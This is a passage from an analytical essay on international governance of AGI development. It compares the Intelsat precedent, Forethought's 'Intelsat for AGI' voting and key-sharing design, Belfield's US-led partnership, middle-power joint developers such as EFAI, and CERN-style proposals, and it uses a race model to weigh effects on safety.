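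The race model gives a rough idea of when nationalisation would help. Suppose the leading American developer has a capability of 1.0, its American rival 0.95 and China 0.8. The American rival's enmity is 0.5 and China's is 1. The American rival limits the leader's safety level to 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1. If the government merges the two American developers without any gain in capability, only China limits safety, which can rise to 0.2. But if China responds with its own national project and reaches 0.95, safety falls to 0.05, half its level before the merger. In this example, nationalisation makes the race safer only if China's response closes less than half of its capability gap with the merged developer.

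## Intelsat and the proposal for an Intelsat for AGI

A national project would shut out America's allies as well as China. The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. Instead, it shared ownership and some control with its allies through Intelsat, the satellite consortium that Bostrom compares with his own plan. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that Intelsat is a useful precedent for AGI. The group took no position then on whether a multilateral developer was a good idea, but in January 2026 it published a detailed design for one.

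### AT&T's plan and the government's answer

In the summer of 1960, AT&T told the Federal Communications Commission that it planned to build a global satellite system. The company owned most of America's telephone network, handled almost all international calls from the United States, and had done some of the most important research on communications satellites. It favoured medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so the system would have needed many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. A geosynchronous system would have needed fewer satellites and simpler stations, because its satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation, but the technology was less mature. AT&T's plan was therefore probably the fastest way to get an international service, though it would mainly have connected America and Europe, where most of the traffic was.

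The government wanted more than that. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how America could win the space race. They suggested, among other things, a satellite system that also covered poor countries, which might otherwise move closer to the Soviet Union. Kennedy announced it in May, in the same speech that set the goal of a moon landing. The armed forces also preferred geosynchronous satellites, because soldiers might be able to carry the ground stations.

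Officials then argued about who should own the system. The Defense Department favoured private ownership because it thought legislation would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could handle the negotiations with foreign governments, and the Justice Department wanted public ownership because it feared a monopoly. The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 was a compromise that created a private company with a public task, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). According to a COMSAT booklet (1978), the company started on 1 February 1963, and its task was to set up a global commercial system in cooperation with other countries.

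Half of COMSAT's shares went to telecommunications carriers and half to the general public. Each group had six of the board's fifteen seats, and the president appointed the other three directors. COMSAT raised $200 million, about $2 billion in today's money, by selling its shares in June 1964, and investors wanted to buy more shares than it offered.

AT&T lost the chance to own the satellite system, but as a carrier it could buy shares in the company that would manage it. This was an easy way to accommodate the obvious loser. It worked partly because the government acted early, when AT&T had research and a plan but no commercial satellite service to give up.

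### The 1964 agreement

Within a month of the Act, American officials had decided to negotiate with a few allies rather than through the United Nations, where they feared that the Soviet Union would stall and developing countries would insist on equal votes. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they didn't have the technology, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The parties signed an interim agreement on 20 August 1964, two years after the Act. An interim agreement lets a project start quickly and commits the parties to renegotiate its terms later.

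The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave Intelsat's members weighted votes. Each member had a quota that set both its votes and its share of the cost. The negotiators based quotas on telephone traffic and counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American quota. The United States got 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%.

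The rules gave the United States control of most things but not everything:

- Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, which the Americans had by themselves. They could not hold a valid meeting alone, however, because members with another 8.5 points had to attend.
- Fourteen kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, needed the American votes plus 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5 of these, so at least 4 had to come from Europe.
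- If members still disagreed after sixty days, some of the decisions needed to get the first system running required only 8.5 extra points. The three non-European allies had exactly that many.

A united Europe could therefore delay the first system but not stop it. No group could act against the United States, because all the other members together had only 39%.

Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% of the votes, and the original members' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 61 × 0.83, or 50.6%. Forethought gives a starting share of 60.1% and a minimum of 50.5%. The treaty's 61% is probably right, because a starting share of 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%, and the Americans would hardly have accepted a formula under which they could lose their majority.

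In practice, members made most decisions unanimously, perhaps because the allies were content or because they saw little point in forcing votes they would lose.

COMSAT cast America's votes and managed the project, but hired other companies to build the satellites. Contracts above $500,000 needed the approval of Intelsat's governing committee. When bids were equally good, COMSAT had to try to spread the work among members roughly in proportion to their quotas. Members could use any inventions from this work in Intelsat's equipment without paying royalties, except inventions related to launching, which used rockets that could also carry nuclear warheads.

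COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed, so Early Bird was in orbit by April 1965, eight months after the signing. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing but about two years after the treaty's target.

The US government also protected Intelsat from competition. It pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that the company would rather use satellites than lay new cables. In 1965 a presidential memorandum prohibited launches of rival communications satellites from the United States. Western Europe had no suitable rocket until 1979, so an ally that wanted a separate system had to ask the Americans to launch it.

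### Renegotiation and privatisation

The allies had accepted American control in 1964 partly because it was temporary. The interim agreement required the United States to convene a conference on permanent terms, which the parties hoped would take effect by January 1970. Negotiations began in 1969, but the new terms took effect only in February 1973. The interim terms stayed in force until then, so the United States kept control during the delay.

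The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), took away much of America's power. No country could cast more than 40% of the votes on the new board of governors, however much it used the system. A substantive decision needed two-thirds of the votes and at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of how many votes they held. The United States could still usually block a decision with its 40%, although an almost unanimous board could overrule it. To pass a decision, it needed another 27 percentage points from other members. COMSAT managed the system for six more years before Intelsat's own staff took over.

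Members also became freer to build separate systems. They had to consult Intelsat first, but its findings were only recommendations, and the agreement did not apply to systems built solely for national security.

The United States had expected to lose power at this stage. It had wanted control early on, when members would choose the type of satellite, and they had made that choice by 1973. All sides had also expected America's technological lead to shrink.

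Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Domestic systems began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its rules banned price discrimination, so when competition forced down prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor ones as well. After the Cold War ended, rich members no longer saw much reason to support it, and they privatised it in 2001. The treaty organisation continued under a new name and has 149 member states, according to ITSO (2026). SES, another satellite company, has since bought the private business for $3.1 billion in cash plus a share of any future sales of radio spectrum, according to terms published by Intelsat.

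### The design for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model and includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but it is specific enough to check, unlike most proposals of this kind. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

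The project has two main aims. The first is to secure a temporary monopoly on developing AGI, so that the developer can slow down when the work becomes dangerous. Forethought thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. The second aim is to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence.

Intelsat for AGI would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important suppliers to the chip industry. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chances that China will take part. Taiwan and China could both join later as ordinary members.

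| Who holds the equity | Share | How they get it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Free, half split equally by country and half by population |
| Other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | Buy it in stages |

A country is in good standing if it has not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. A country in good standing would also get access to some of the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the project's members. The free equity is small, since even India, the most populous country, would get only about 1%, roughly the minimum holding for a seat on the board of governors.

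The project would hire one or more existing developers, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would own the models they built. Members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project. Under the draft treaty, anyone in a member country who wanted to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold in the Sanders bill, would need the project's approval. They would also have to accept oversight to ensure the model was not learning to automate a meaningful part of AI research. Companies could therefore keep selling smaller models, and perhaps some large ones.

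This would end most of the race between American companies once the project was running. Before then it could make the race worse, because the developer in the lead when the project chose its contractor would have the best chance of being chosen. Governments could reduce that risk by announcing early that they would choose on other grounds, such as a company's safety record.

Forethought also wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to put it far ahead of everyone else. It accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks that is worth it because the developers would have more control over the last stages. The plan makes sense only if the governments involved really would slow down at that point. But if costs keep rising, the largest run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments that had spent several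 times that amount would be under heavy pressure to use what they had bought.

### Counting the votes

Members would have votes in proportion to their equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, as it could in Intelsat. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include which company gets the contract, when to deploy a model or release its weights, whether to amend the treaty, and what limits to place on the values that developers give the AI.

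If every share carries votes, the Americans need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The other eight founders have 15 points between them, so all nine together have 67%, which is just enough. If any founder with more than a third of a point refused, the Americans would need votes from countries that joined later.

But companies and individuals would get no votes with their shares. Their purchases would reduce the total number of votes, so the American share of the votes would rise. The 10% reserve may not carry votes either. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as one of the extra benefits of membership, and many countries in good standing would not be members.

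| Which shares vote | US share of votes | All founders' share | Could the US pass major decisions alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | 67% | No |
| All except the 10% reserve | 52/90 = 57.8% | 67/90 = 74.4% | No |
| All except the 23%, which companies buy | 52/77 = 67.5% | 67/77 = 87.0% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 52/67 = 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

The United States would have two-thirds of the votes if 22% of the equity were non-voting. That could easily be true on the first day, because the 23% would go on sale in stages. Unless unsold shares count towards the total, the United States would start with at least 67.5% of the votes. It could then choose the contractor and set the limits on the AI's values without any ally's agreement.

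The main text of the proposal would prevent this with a second rule, which requires two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) to agree to any major decision. The United States would need five of its eight partners, and any four founders could block a decision. This rule is the only check left when the American share of the vote passes two-thirds, but the draft treaty omits it. The omission is probably a mistake, but it would leave the allies much weaker if negotiators worked from the draft.

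The rule also matters if one country buys most of the shares on sale. If China bought the entire 23%, it and the United States would together have 75% of the votes and could make every major decision over the objections of all the other founders.

Intelsat's 1964 rule was sturdier because it required a fixed number of points on top of the largest member's own votes, so the Americans would need allied support however large their share grew. If they had 67.5% of the votes in the new project, they would still need supporters with more than a third of the remaining votes under a 12.5-point rule.

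Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) tentatively concludes that Western allies would accept weighted voting. Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where they have about 3% and 1% of the votes. The United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority after failing to get weighted voting there. The overview is rough, since it took about twenty hours and much of its information came from conversations with language models.

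It also contains some evidence for the opposite conclusion. Organisations that deal with security tend to require unanimity, as NATO does, and the Dutch may be relaxed about a 1% vote in a bank because a bank can't threaten their independence. ITER, the international fusion project, may be a closer comparison, since its members are developing a new technology together. It weights votes by contribution but requires unanimity for the budget, new members and many other decisions.

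### Kill switches and split keys

Votes would not help the allies much if the United States could seize the computers, so half of the project's computing power would be on American soil and the rest in other founding countries. Every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for all the data centres, but Forethought does not settle whether one founder could use them alone. If so, New Zealand could shut down the whole project, and the Americans would surely not agree to that. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

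The founders would also divide control of the model weights. The project would encrypt them, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. A standard method called Shamir's secret sharing can do this. Just as two points determine a straight line, six points determine a certain type of curve. The project could hide the decryption key in such a curve and give each of the nine founders one point on it. Any six founders could work out the key together, but five could learn nothing about it.

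This protects a stored copy of the weights better than one in use. Computers ordinarily have to decrypt a model to run it, and a government that controls the building has many ways to get at the decrypted weights. Special hardware can make this harder, but allies would have to trust it to keep out the country that probably designed it. The United States would also still have most of the researchers, who could train a similar model.

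The draft treaty is meant to be temporary. The parties would make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first, and an expert committee could decide when the project had reached AGI. Waiting helped the allies in Intelsat because America's lead was shrinking. With AGI, the lead might grow enormously in five years, and Forethought concedes that a country that expects this has less reason to trade away its later influence. The draft also has no provision for failed talks. Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force for three years after their target date, and a similar delay after AGI could make American control permanent.

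Forethought suggests that allies could encourage the United States to agree to an Intelsat for AGI by offering to share the cost, contribute researchers and guarantee supplies of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or build their own AGI project. Forethought admits that such threats are far from likely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if leaders expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A related note in Forethought's *Article Series* proposes that the United States pause frontier development for a month once AI crosses agreed thresholds, and use the time to convene other countries to draft treaties.

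### Belfield's partnership, in which America decides

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield considers the F-35 fighter programme the closest model. Lockheed Martin leads it, with subcontractors in several countries. Allies belong to one of three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft.

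Allies would probably have no votes. Belfield thinks voting would risk gridlock or the US government being outvoted, so Washington would consult its partners and then decide. Allies could negotiate terms before joining, raise objections later, and leave if they were unhappy. The threat to leave would give them some leverage while the project still needed their money and chips, but much less once it had built AGI, because all the data centres would be in the United States, under American guard.

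The partnership would grow in five steps.

1. Governments agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. The partnership trains a frontier model to show that it can.
3. If the pilot succeeds, members pay for a larger cluster and a larger model, and repeat this every year or two.
4. The partnership absorbs the remaining private and national projects. No law would ban them, but chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps for a time only to the partnership.
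5. It makes agreements with adversaries, who could check on its work.

Belfield's plan is easier to start than Forethought's design, because governments could try the pilot without committing to a monopoly. But only the fourth step would do much to reduce racing. Belfield intends the partnership to work with the companies, but any developer that stayed outside would have one more competitor during the first three steps.

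The case for joining also depends on how expensive training becomes. Belfield expected that only the richest companies and states would be able to afford it, which would make companies willing to share the cost. Costs may still outgrow private capital, but Anthropic's record share offering suggests that they haven't yet.

Belfield ranks the partnership above both private companies and a national project for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostility between countries and resistance to misuse. It ranks second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are personal judgements, and the first few depend on allies having real influence. If the US only listens to its allies, China may see little difference between the partnership and a national project.

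| | Intelsat in 1964 | Forethought's design | Belfield's partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| American control | 61% of votes, but 12.5 points of allied support for important decisions | 52% of equity, with two-thirds of votes for major decisions | Washington decides after consulting allies |
| Who does the technical work | Companies hired by COMSAT | One or more AI companies under contract | A lead company and subcontractors |
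| Projects outside it | Needed American rockets | Need permission for the largest training runs | Wait longer for the best chips |
| Rival power | The Soviet Union built its own system | China may join, but not as a founder | China stays out |

### How well the satellite precedent fits

Intelsat shows that a country with a large lead will sometimes share control of an important technology, and a small group can agree on terms within two years. It is weaker evidence that sharing control reduces racing. The Americans wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union, and a joint system was a way to win support in developing countries. Nobody worried that a satellite built too quickly might escape control, so Intelsat never had to persuade its members to slow down.

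A more familiar objection is that AGI will matter far more to armed forces than communications satellites did, and Forethought agrees that it will. Intelsat's members kept the most sensitive parts separate by leaving launch technology out of the sharing rules, and their armed forces built their own classified systems. Military and civilian satellites could coexist because the military ones did not threaten the purpose of the civilian ones. But an AGI model that can do civilian research can probably do weapons research as well. If the treaty let members train their own models for national security, as the 1971 agreement let them build their own satellites, the Pentagon could restart the race immediately.

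Forethought replies that a small membership would make secrets easier to share, especially within the Five Eyes. It also suggests giving only the founders full technical access, and hopes that AI might help check that nobody uses the models for military purposes. The first reply is reasonable, but the 2026 design has four founders from outside the Five Eyes. Washington would have to trust all four, because each would hold part of the key to the weights.

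Private ownership is a bigger obstacle. The American government had paid for much of the early satellite research and controlled the rockets, so AT&T could not launch anything without its help. Today companies own nearly all the chips used for frontier AI and employ the people who know how to use them. Forethought expects governments to become more involved as AI needs more energy and money and as its military importance and dangers become clearer. It admits that nobody knows whether this will happen in time.

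The two designs offer companies contracts and the chance to invest in order to gain their support, much as the 1962 Act did with the carriers. But the carriers gave up a business that did not yet exist, while Anthropic already has shareholders who are counting on what it builds next. Under Forethought's ban, much of that future business would go to whichever company won the contract.

Europe had little to bargain with in the 1964 Intelsat negotiations, but the United States now depends on other countries for chips. The Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines that nobody else can supply, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the leading chips. Forethought thinks this dependence gives the United States more reason to cooperate and would get allies better terms. It accepts that negotiations might also take longer as a result, since Intelsat came together quickly partly because the Europeans had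 no alternative.

However, the most important supplier, Taiwan, is in the weakest position. It would not be a founder in Forethought's design, so it would hold no part of the key and have no say under the six-of-nine rule. Belfield includes Taiwan among the allies, but doubts that East Asian countries could credibly threaten to stop supplying America while they depend on it for defence against China. The Netherlands could probably make that threat more credibly, although it would also be risking its own security guarantee.

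The comparison with the 1960s is least reassuring when applied to China. The Soviet Union lagged in communications satellites and had little need of an international system, because most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. It did not set up a rival, Intersputnik, until 1971, and that remained small. China, by contrast, has AI developers close to the frontier and a strong reason to fear being left behind.

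Forethought wants China to join as an ordinary member, and offers countries in good standing a share of the profits even if they don't join. These free shares would change little. In the earlier illustration, a great power had an enmity of 0.8 and AGI was worth $20 trillion to its owner. A free 1% share would then be worth $200 billion, and would lower enmity only to about 0.78. If China bought all of the 23% on sale, its enmity would fall to about 0.43, not counting what it paid for the shares. That might make a difference to the race, but Washington would have to let its main rival own that much of the project, and Beijing would have to believe that its shares were safe.

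Belfield argues that Chinese membership is neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage. The partnership would use export controls to keep China behind, and would try to reassure it by sharing information about training runs and perhaps allowing inspections. Belfield also argues that a surprise attack would be harder to plan in secret if several allies and companies were involved. This might reassure China somewhat, but the countries offering the reassurance would also be denying it chips.

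## A joint developer for countries outside the United States and China

Intelsat for AGI and Belfield's partnership both depend on the United States agreeing to share. Its allies learned how quickly it could stop sharing when it restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. Anthropic had offered Mythos, the more advanced of the two, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign access (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). The government later lifted the restrictions.

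The allies could instead build advanced AI together, without either superpower. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for "AI bridge powers," countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. It leaves the choice of members open. Its 29 contributors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the lead drafter, Charles Martinet of Oxford.

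### Why not buy, borrow or back a champion?

Buying access to closed models such as Claude or GPT costs little at first and gives a country AI that is only months behind the best. But the supplier or its government can end the service, and could copy sensitive data that passes through it. Abecassis and colleagues wrote this seven months before the June order, and the order makes their warning look reasonable.

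Nobody can switch off an open model once a country has its own copy of the weights. Abecassis and colleagues object that some licences forbid military use, and that governments will probably stop developers from publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough. They give inconsistent estimates of how far behind open models are, with more than six months in their comparison of strategies but three months for some capabilities elsewhere. Either lag would be acceptable for a tax office, so the case against open models depends mostly on whether developers keep publishing them.

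A national champion such as France's Mistral gives a country more control, but each country then pays separately for much the same work. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) adds that champions struggle to find customers. In July 2025 Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market in France, while ChatGPT had about 80% of the market worldwide. Foreign companies can also buy a champion, as the American chipmaker AMD did with Finland's Silo AI after Silo had benefited from publicly funded supercomputers.

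### How the partnership would work

The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, but the cost of training it does not. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion. A country working alone would pay all of it, while ten equal partners would pay $660 million each.

The partnership would have a few core sites rather than one for each member, because researchers do better work with enough good colleagues nearby. Members' data centres elsewhere could do some of the training, although Abecassis and colleagues accept that computing power works somewhat better in one place. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and would receive either equal rights to use the models or rights in proportion to their contributions. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. They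 would also need rules for trade secrets, which matter more than patents in frontier AI.

Member states would oversee the partnership, but appointed managers would run it, because the need for consensus has slowed earlier international projects. Abecassis and colleagues don't propose voting rules, so it is unclear who could order the managers to pause, the power that matters most for the race.

### The Airbus alternative

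In a proposal published by the Public AI Network, Tan and colleagues propose a company modelled on Airbus. European governments created Airbus because their separate aircraft makers were too small to compete with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. France and Germany began it, and Britain and Spain joined later. The governments provided finance and promised to buy aircraft. France specialised in avionics and final assembly, Germany in fuselages, Britain in wings and Spain in tails.

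In the AI version, each country would choose a "national entity," which could be a private company like Mistral or Canada's Cohere, or a public laboratory like Japan's RIKEN. Together they would form a Public AI Company that trained the large base models and sold them as a single product. The national entities would then adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres, much as different national airlines fly the same aircraft.

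| | Company that several states own | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | States or their national entities take shares under existing company law | States negotiate a treaty, and parliaments usually have to ratify it |
| Where the money comes from | Shareholders, lenders and customers | Mostly members' contributions |
| Who directs it | A board with duties to the company | A council of member states |
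| How it can end | Sale, merger or bankruptcy | Members withdraw or dissolve it |
| Why it might race | It needs customers | Its members want to catch up |

A company is easier to start. Tan and colleagues think ten people from two laboratories could build a first product in three months, with about $150,000 of computing time. They would avoid permanent national quotas, so that governments couldn't demand work for their own firms, and would agree in advance how to close the company if it failed. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan similarly advise middle powers to begin with problems for which good data and technology already exist.

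The drawback of a company is that it has to sell something. Tan and colleagues want its survival to depend on competing with ChatGPT and Claude, which would give it the same reason to hurry that OpenAI and Anthropic have. A treaty body with a guaranteed budget could take longer if its members allowed it.

Airbus is also a discouraging precedent for speed. It began in 1970 and didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. A joint AI developer would have to catch up with companies whose models become several times more capable every year, which Boeing's aircraft did not.

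### Chips and money

Abecassis and colleagues use data from Epoch AI, a research group, which measures computing power in equivalents of a single Nvidia H100 chip. In October 2025 the United States had 1,079,000 H100 equivalents, China had 231,000, and the six other G7 countries together had about 79,000, or about a fourteenth of the American total.

These figures cover only the clusters that Epoch AI knew about. In January 2026, Epoch counted chip sales instead and put the world's total above 15 million H100 equivalents, roughly ten times as many. The ratio is therefore more informative than the totals, though it leaves out South Korea, the Netherlands and other likely partners.

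A partnership would have to match only one developer, not the whole United States, but single sites are now approaching the American total. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has room for about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each is equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, so a full campus would hold about a million H100 equivalents, nearly thirteen times what the six allies had.

Costs have also risen faster than projected. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the leading cluster's hardware cost $3 billion in 2025 and project that this will grow 1.9-fold a year, to $20.6 billion in 2028. Epoch AI estimated that Abilene, planned for completion in 2026, would cost about $32 billion including buildings and power equipment. If chips, servers and networking make up two-thirds of that, the hardware costs about $21 billion, so the industry was on course to reach the 2028 figure two years early. Early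 in 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company planned to invest a combined $650 billion or so that year, mostly in data centres. When the Blueprint came out, the EU had committed a little over €20 billion.

The Blueprint also relies on five European "gigafactories," each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. But the EU did not open its call for proposals, now for seven sites, until 30 July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Few are likely to be running by the end of 2027. Seven such sites would together hold more chips than Abilene, but a joint developer would have to share them with companies and universities.

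Abecassis and colleagues reply that money isn't the only thing that matters, since DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier while spending much less. That is true, but both did so by following the leaders, a strategy the Blueprint rejects. The evidence suggests that bridge powers could afford to train a good model, but it doesn't show that they could keep up with the leaders, which Abecassis and colleagues concede would probably take significantly more investment.

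### The 87 researchers

By their count, 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or currently work in, a country other than the United States and China. They took the list in October 2025 from Google Scholar profiles labeled "machine learning." A Canadian who has spent fifteen years at Google in California counts towards the 87, as does a Chinese researcher who works in Toronto.

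The number is not very surprising, because about 79% of the world's people live outside the United States and China, so 100 people chosen at random would include about 79 from elsewhere. Some of the 87 may come from countries such as Russia or Iran, which would be unlikely partners. Citations build up over decades, so the list favours senior academics over the engineers who know how to run a training job on 100,000 chips.

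The figure therefore describes people whom a partnership might try to recruit, rather than an existing workforce. A summary on the OECD's AI website, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, states that these countries "possess" a majority of the world's top researchers, but the count doesn't establish that. The Blueprint would need to separate researchers who already work in bridge powers from those who would have to move there.

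Abecassis and colleagues give a good reason to care about recruitment. Meta had plenty of chips and data but struggled to reach the frontier, which they attribute partly to a shortage of leading researchers. They hope that large salaries, enough computing power and a responsible mission would bring people home. The mission costs little, but the developer would have to compete with the richest companies in the world on salaries and computing power.

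### Europe's first joint laboratory

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory (Élysée, *Europe Launches EFAI*, 2026). It should begin work in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). This is the closest any governments have come to the Blueprint, though Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea are not among the founders.

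EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million of this over five years, or €160 million a year. AMD, the American chipmaker that bought Silo AI, is one of these founding partners, although the project is meant to make Europe less dependent.

The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of GPU (AI chip) time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running nonstop. If these are H100s working at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. EFAI would need its entire allowance for about three and a half years to train one model with that much computation, although newer chips would shorten this.

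EFAI's founders don't seem to be planning such a model. They want research that goes beyond large language models and is too slow to pay off for venture capital but too demanding for universities. EFAI will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which three or more EU countries can set up with the Commission's approval and without a new treaty.

Other European steps in 2026 were further from a joint developer. Nineteen EU countries plan to direct more than €10 billion into industrial AI (Krempl, 2026, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to advance this kind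 of cooperation.

### Would another developer make the race worse?

The Blueprint aims to add a competitor at the frontier, and in the race model more competitors usually mean less safety. With capabilities drawn at random and enmity at 1, adding a sixth team lowers average safety from 0.17 to 0.14.

The effect depends on how close the newcomer gets to the leader. In the earlier nationalisation example, the leading American developer had a capability of 1.0, and competition from a rival at 0.95 kept the leader's safety level at 0.1. A partnership at 0.5 would be too far behind to change this. But if it reached 0.97 and had the same enmity as the rival, 0.5, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.06. At its present size, EFAI is probably too far from the frontier to do this harm, but the objection becomes serious if the Blueprint succeeds.

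A partnership at 0.97 would still do no harm if its enmity were 0.3 or less. Countries that didn't much mind who won could have enmity that low, but the Blueprint appeals to potential members by stressing how much they have to lose. Abecassis and colleagues warn that countries without frontier AI could be shut out of whole sectors of the economy. European leaders already talk about AI in competitive terms. At the December summit, where eight large companies pledged to work together on AI projects, President Macron said "we can win this race," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

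The Blueprint offers three benefits that might outweigh this danger. One is bargaining power, since countries with their own advanced models would have more say over international rules. This would reduce racing only if the partnership's models were good enough to worry Washington and Beijing, and its members used their influence to get safety rules rather than cheaper chips or better trade terms. The partnership could also make the allies' threat to build their own AGI, which Forethought discusses, more believable in negotiations over an Intelsat for AGI. But the partnership would need American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, so the United States could respond by refusing to sell them.

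Because the partnership wouldn't have to satisfy shareholders every quarter, it could also spend more on making AI trustworthy and look for alternatives to ever-larger models. This helps if the work produces safety methods that the leading companies can use. But if it produces a cheaper route to powerful AI, publishing the results would help other developers catch up with the leader. EFAI plans to work through open science, so it will need to decide which discoveries are safe to publish.

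Finally, a responsible employer might force other developers to take safety more seriously to keep their staff. Amodei describes a similar effect from Anthropic's hiring. For this to work, many researchers would have to care enough about safety to change jobs, and the partnership would have to offer them comparable work. Companies would also have to respond by becoming more careful rather than just paying more. If the most careful people left the leading companies, those companies would have fewer employees willing to object to a dangerous release.

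Bridge powers may have cheaper ways to gain influence than building a joint developer. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but argues that middle powers can keep some freedom of choice by working together. Winter-Levy and colleagues think the right strategy depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. Countries can use the alternatives if the gap is small, but a partnership would struggle to catch up if the gap is large and progress is fast. A joint developer therefore makes most sense if the gap is large but progress is slow enough for latecomers to catch up.

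Winter-Levy and colleagues find that control over an essential part of the AI supply chain is valuable in almost every scenario. The Netherlands already has such control through ASML. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a roughly $10 million call for grant proposals, adds that middle powers could test models independently and verify agreements between the United States and China. Neither role requires training a frontier model, and China may find it easier to trust an inspector that isn't also a competitor.

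## One international laboratory: CERN for AI and MAGIC

A joint developer made up of bridge powers would leave the United States and China racing each other. Some people would rather bring as many countries as possible, including those two, into one international laboratory. They often call it a "CERN for AI," after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they use the name for at least three different institutions:

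- a shared facility that gives researchers computing power they could not afford alone
- a research institute that studies AI safety and tests other people's models
- a civilian project in which countries and companies pool their resources to build frontier models

The most drastic proposal, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), adds a ban on all other advanced AI development to the third of these.

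### CERN's treaty and budget

CERN's founding treaty came into force in 1954, after European governments agreed to share the cost of machines that none of them could afford alone. CERN now has 25 members, all European except Israel. Chatham House argues that CERN is better protected from political pressure than any national laboratory because it has direct government funding and the legal immunities of an intergovernmental organisation.

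Each member sends two delegates to CERN's council, one for its government and one for its scientists, but has a single vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, while the budget needs two-thirds. Contributions roughly follow national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the total and has the same vote as Estonia. The United States has never been a member. Nobody has tried these rules with a country that would supply most of the money and technology, and Intelsat's history suggests that such a country would ask for votes to be weighted.

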